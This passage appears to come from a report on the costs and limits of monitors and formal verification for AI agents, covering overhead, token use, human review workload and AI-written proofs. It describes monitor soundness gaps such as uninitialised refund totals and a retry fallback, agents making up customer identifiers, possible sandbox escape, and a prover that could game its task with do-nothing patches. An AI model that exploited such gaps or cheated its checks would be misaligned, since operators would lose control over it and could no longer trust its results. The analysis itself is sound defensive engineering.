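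The monitor's proof by induction assumes that each order's recorded refund total is correct at the start. Suppose the shop installs the monitor today and sets every total to zero, although staff have already refunded $400 on one order by telephone. The monitor could then allow another $500 on that order without approval, even though the proof is valid. The engineers can prevent this by importing past refunds before they switch the monitor on.

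Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. The shop's engineers can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed monitor with that of the verified version, but a customer who deals with the agent over the internet cannot. Ammann suggests combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This would let outsiders check what is running, but it would add that hardware to the trusted base.

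Harm to other people's systems is the hardest of these problems for a check on tool calls to prevent. A reply to Dickson's essay points out that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but not a proof that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The retail agent might crash a supplier's system by sending it a valid order. The shop can limit the hosts its agent contacts and the format and rate of its requests, but it would need a model of the supplier's software to prove those requests harmless.

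## What does verification cost in time, labour and lost work?

When an organisation puts a monitor between its agent and the agent's tools, every tool call has to wait for a check. If the monitor blocks a call, the language model has to try again, and some of the blocked actions were harmless. People have to write the rules and revise them whenever the organisation's tools or practices change. If the organisation also wants a proof that the monitor works, a person or an AI system has to produce one. The delay from a single check is the easiest of these burdens to measure and often the smallest.

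### How long the checks take

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues compared the overhead reported for six enforcement systems, and only AgentSpec's figures were in milliseconds. They found no measurement of how much longer a whole task takes. However, Kamath and colleagues give average task times for Agent-C, which made tasks take 44% longer.

A check that takes 3 milliseconds, about as long as AgentSpec's, adds 0.06 seconds to a run with 20 tool calls. Agent-C's much larger increase includes the time spent running the solver and regenerating text after a rejection. Human approval can add more time than the checks. If 5% of runs wait three minutes for a person to decide, the average run takes 0.05 × 180 = 9 seconds longer, which is 150 times the delay from the 3-millisecond checks. The other 95% of runs lose almost no time.

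To make systems comparable, Dantas and colleagues propose reporting three numbers for each: the share C of the required safety properties that it can express, its safe success rate SSR, and its overhead L. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on one. Among the systems that no other dominates, a company would choose the one with the highest SSR that also satisfies

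L ≤ L_budget and C ≥ C_min

With the model Qwen3-32B, for example, Agent-C had a safe success rate of 53.3% on retail tasks and added an average of 147 seconds per task, while AgentSpec had a rate of 37.4% and added 76 seconds. A shop that could accept a delay of 100 seconds would have to choose AgentSpec, and one that could accept 150 would choose Agent-C, provided that each could express enough of the shop's rules. Dantas and colleagues found no study that reports all three numbers consistently on the same tasks.

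### The "verifier tax"

A prompted language model is a much more expensive checker than a short program. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured the cost on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model proposes a tool call and the software executes it immediately.
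- **Triad:** the same model plans the next step, proposes an action, and then acts as a verifier that can reject the proposal.
- **Triad-Safety:** this works like Triad, but the verifier's prompt also contains the company's rules.

The experiment ran each task three times with each model and design, for a total of 165 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 2,970 conversations. When the verifier rejects a proposal, it gives a reason and the model tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the software accepts the last proposal anyway. This fallback would make even a monitor with perfect judgement unsound, so the experiment does not test formal enforcement.

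A separate script audited each conversation for three kinds of violation: changing data before confirming the customer's identity, acting without explicit consent, and using identifiers that the agent had made up. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the share completed without any violation in brackets:

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
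| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, including all four without a verifier. Adding a verifier never lowered the rate, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from one conversation in 150 to eight. Dantas and colleagues cite this study for the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, but these figures do not support that claim. Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating.

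Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved invented identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task with full marks. Sah and colleagues suggest a "strict grounding gate", a program that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier source. This is an ordinary safety property:

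G(use(id) ⇒ O received(id))

Here "received" should include both tool results and what the customer has typed. Otherwise the gate would block the first account lookup, which uses a name or email address from the customer. Sah and colleagues did not test such a gate.

They also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations. In the abstract, this is a share of non-compliant actions, but in the introduction and conclusion it is a share of episodes, meaning whole conversations. The calculation uses actions. In GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations, the verifier rejected 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. So when an agent's proposal goes through by default after three rejections, those rejections count as three interceptions even though the violation takes place.

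But the fallback explains very few of the violations. It applied in only 28 of the 1,980 conversations with a verifier, and one of those ended in success. In nearly all the other unsafe successes, the verifier must have approved the action that broke a rule. The verifier and the audit script therefore probably applied different standards, and the 94% is a poor guide to how well the verifier protected customers.

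### What the extra calls buy

The two designs with a verifier used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the baseline, and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, Triad-Safety raised the average from 32,500 tokens per conversation to 90,100. Tokens rose faster than calls because the model processes the whole conversation again on each call, and the conversation now also contains plans and the verifier's comments. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, Triad used 130,200 tokens per conversation on average, but the longest 5% of conversations, measured in tokens, used about 355,000 or more.

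If each conversation used 57,600 extra tokens, 100,000 conversations a day would use an extra 5.76 billion, which would cost $5,760 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Part of this cost is for planning, because both designs add a planner as well as a verifier. A program can check fixed rules without using any tokens, but the model still uses some when it has to try again.

After the verifier intervened, the small models' overall success rate was only about 6% to 26%, depending on the model and tasks. Conversations without rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with rejections alone, 13.1% with tool errors alone, and 7.7% with both. Difficult tasks may produce more rejections, so the rejections did not necessarily cause the lower success rates. Allowing more attempts would probably not have helped, because in the 28 stuck conversations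 the verifier gave the same reason every time. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it as far as 80 brought no further gain.

Stronger models do not remove the problem. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 computer tasks, each with a hazard added. In one task, the agent had to clear the user's YouTube history without deleting the rest of the browsing history. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. Gemini 3 Pro then checked each action before it ran, with at most two retries before the run ended. This guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had previously been safe. Safe completions stayed at 28, while unsafe ones fell to 15.

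The guard judged 79.9% of 324 labelled actions correctly, but only about half of the actions from tasks with added hazards. Like the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study, it was a prompted model that had to detect the danger itself.

### Why Agent-C gave different results

In the Agent-C experiments, enforcement raised the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules. Some of those agents used far more capable models than Sah and colleagues did, but that cannot fully explain the difference in results. Qwen3-8B is smaller than GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, yet with Agent-C it completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the rules.

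Agent-C and Triad differ partly in how they check actions. Agent-C's solver evaluates recorded facts, such as whether an earlier lookup returned the owner of the order. Triad's verifier uses the same model that proposed the action, working from the same conversation, so it can easily repeat the mistake. Agent-C also never executes a call that failed its check.

Triad and Agent-C also differ in what the model sees after a rejection. In Triad, the model reads the verifier's criticism and continues from there. Agent-C discards the failed call, so the model does not normally read about the rejection unless its retries run out. Dantas and colleagues suggest this might matter because a model rarely encounters refusals in its training data, so it may make more mistakes after one. If it makes an error with probability ε at each familiar step, the expected number of errors in T steps is at most about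 Tε. If errors lead to further unfamiliar situations, the bound can grow to about T²ε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, these bounds are 0.02 and 0.4 errors. Agent-C's results fit this hypothesis, but neither experiment tested it.

The two studies also count violations differently. Kamath and colleagues require a lookup that returns the order's owner, but they do not require the customer to have supplied the email address. If an agent guessed the address correctly, Agent-C would count the run as compliant, while Sah and colleagues' audit would probably count it as a violation. The two studies' safe success rates are therefore not directly comparable. A fair test would run the same model under both monitors and audit all the traces with one script.

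### Five thousand mistaken blocks a day

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 runs a day and the monitor wrongly blocks something in 5% of them. If a person spends three minutes reviewing each of these 5,000 runs, the reviews take 250 hours a day, which requires about 36 people working seven hours each.

More generally, if N is the number of runs, f the share with a false block, r the share of those from which the agent recovers without help, and t the review time in minutes, the daily hours of review are

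H = N · f · (1 − r) · t / 60

The table assumes that every false block goes to a person, so r = 0:

| Runs with a false block | Cases a day | 30 seconds each | 3 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.8 hours | 5 hours | 17 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 hours | 50 hours | 167 hours |
| 5% | 5,000 | 42 hours | 250 hours | 833 hours |
| 15% | 15,000 | 125 hours | 750 hours | 2,500 hours |

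Tether's false-block rates on its two benchmarks, 2.3% and 5.0%, would produce 2,300 and 5,000 cases to review a day. The time each review takes matters as much as the rate. A reviewer might approve a refund to a known card in 30 seconds, but checking whether a long shell command is harmless could take ten minutes. Shortening reviews is risky because a rushed reviewer may approve a harmful action.

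How many of the 5,000 cases reach a person depends heavily on how often the agent recovers by finding another permitted way to finish. If it recovers in 80% of cases, 1,000 reach a person. At 20%, which is close to the rates that Sah and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B, 4,000 do.

A false-block rate per run is also very different from a rate per call. If a run has 20 tool calls and the monitor wrongly blocks each with probability 0.25%, independently of the others, the share of runs affected is

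1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A monitor has to allow 399 of every 400 harmless calls to avoid wrongly interrupting more than about 5% of runs. If it wrongly blocked 5% of harmless calls, it would interrupt 64% of runs.

Whether the reviews are worth paying for depends on what the monitor prevents. If labour costs $30 an hour, a three-minute review costs $1.50, and 5,000 reviews a day cost $7,500. If the monitor stops 100 real violations a day, each one costs $75 to prevent. That is more than the shop would lose on an improper refund for Mei Davis's $54 water bottle, but much less than on a $600 order. The shop could therefore let small refunds through without review and audit them later, though an attacker might then make many small claims.

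The shop could also avoid the review work by refusing blocked requests outright, but it would lose up to 5,000 legitimate tasks a day, and some customers would contact its staff anyway.

### Writing the rules and keeping them current

Writing rules takes the same time whether the agent handles 100 runs or 100,000, while review time grows with the number of runs. If each rule's formula takes two hours to write and check, the roughly 30 that Soteria needed for each benchmark would take about 60 hours.

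Maintaining the formulas can take more time than writing them. Suppose the shop changes two of its 15 tools every month and each tool appears in six formulas. Someone must then recheck 12 formulas a month. At an hour each, that is 144 hours a year, more than twice the time spent writing the formulas. Without these checks, a rule could stop applying because the refund tool has a new name, or could block a harmless new tool.

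Software can rerun its checks after each change, but a person still has to judge the results. A formal model can also save work elsewhere, which offsets some of the effort of building it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that developers can use one as a reference for random testing, for tests after each update, and for generating code. These uses do not depend on a finished proof. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal methods services, so they have an interest in this argument.

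### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Proofs used to take far more work than any other part of verification. Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, ten times as much work as building it. Few companies could justify that much extra work for a refund monitor, even one much smaller than the kernel.

AI systems have quickly changed how much labour a proof takes. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that, in one blockchain design, every accepted transaction can pay its processing fees. Writing it by hand in July 2025 took the developers four person-weeks. They now expect AI agents to do more than 95% of such a proof, leaving about one day's work for a person.

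When proofs take this much less work, most of the remaining work is in the specifications. At the ten-to-one ratio that Jackson and Wing gave in 1996, a specification takes 1 unit of work and its proof takes 10, so the specification is 9% of the total. If AI does 95% of the proof work, 1.5 units remain, and the specification is 67% of them.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) gives a more recent comparison with seL4. With the help of AI agents, they verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. They also found 11 bugs in xv6.

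The work still took a lot of human expertise. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail, helped design its intermediate layers, and wrote prompts totalling about three times the length of their paper. Their theorem covers safety properties, so it does not show that a program will eventually finish, and it also does not rule out one process learning another's secrets. The kernels and theorems differ, so 102 days and 20 person-years are not directly comparable, but the reduction in effort is clearly large.

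The largest project so far is OSS-Verify, which Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents as a way to verify software without years of expert effort. According to Lim and colleagues, the process has four steps:

1. Software compiles a library and one of its existing test programs into a single file for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
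2. It combines this file with formal models of the processor and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem automatically. The theorem rules out memory errors and failed assertions for every input below 64 megabytes, however the modelled operating system responds.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new theorem for the patched version, and Claude proves that instead.

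Claude could cheat at the last step by rewriting a program so that it does nothing and therefore cannot crash. To discourage this, the scoring penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. The developers also log and audit every patch.

Across the 123 libraries, the project found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that a typical file has 18,000 processor instructions, so its 600,000-line proof has about 33 lines per instruction. It also mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

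Some of these proofs rule out more than crashes. If a test program compresses data, decompresses it and checks that the result matches the original, proving that the check never fails also proves that decompression reverses compression.

Not writing specifications by hand saves labour, but it also limits what the proofs cover. Each proof covers only one test program's use of the library and applies to only one compiled file. An updated library therefore needs a new proof, as does a library compiled for a different type of processor. The models do not yet cover programs that run several threads at once. Lim and colleagues list two further ways to reduce the cost: using fewer tokens for each proof, and reusing proofs when libraries share components.

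Lim and colleagues also propose stronger specifications, called verification harnesses. A harness turns its input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules permit, rather than one fixed sequence, so a proof about it covers every program that uses the library correctly. AI agents produced harnesses for 29 libraries, and the researchers checked them by hand. Harnesses are harder to prove than fixed sequences because the prover must handle sequences of any length and data that persists between calls. They have released the harnesses as open challenges.

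### Which parts of an agent become cheaper to verify

Proofs that take less work help most with the ordinary software around the model. A monitor, a label tracker or the gateway that holds the shop's passwords is a small program with a fairly clear job. Verifying libraries like those in OSS-Verify also helps, because an agent may use them to open attachments that an attacker has written. A memory error in one of these libraries could let the attacker take over the agent's software without making a tool call for the monitor to check.

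Formal modelling can also uncover bugs in software for building agents before anyone completes a proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not establish whether the code is correct.

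Verifying sandboxes may also come to take less work. The xv6 theorem shows that an unverified program running in a sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it already has open. A similar guarantee for an agent's sandbox would rule out many of the kernel flaws that could let an agent escape. But xv6 is tiny compared with Linux, and the theorem does not rule out a program leaking secrets.

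Even after a program is proved correct, engineers have to test the software it runs on. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original, for files below one gigabyte. A Claude agent spent a weekend trying to break it with more than 105 million automated tests. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on and the proof did not cover. This kind of testing now takes little labour.

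AI-written proofs do little to reduce the rest of the work. Someone still has to describe what each tool does, decide which refunds need approval, and update those decisions when the business changes. Proving that the monitor is sound would not reduce the 250 hours of daily reviews either, because even a perfectly implemented rule blocks harmless actions if it is too broad. Reducing those hours takes better rules, more accurate records, or an agent that can find another permitted way to finish the task.
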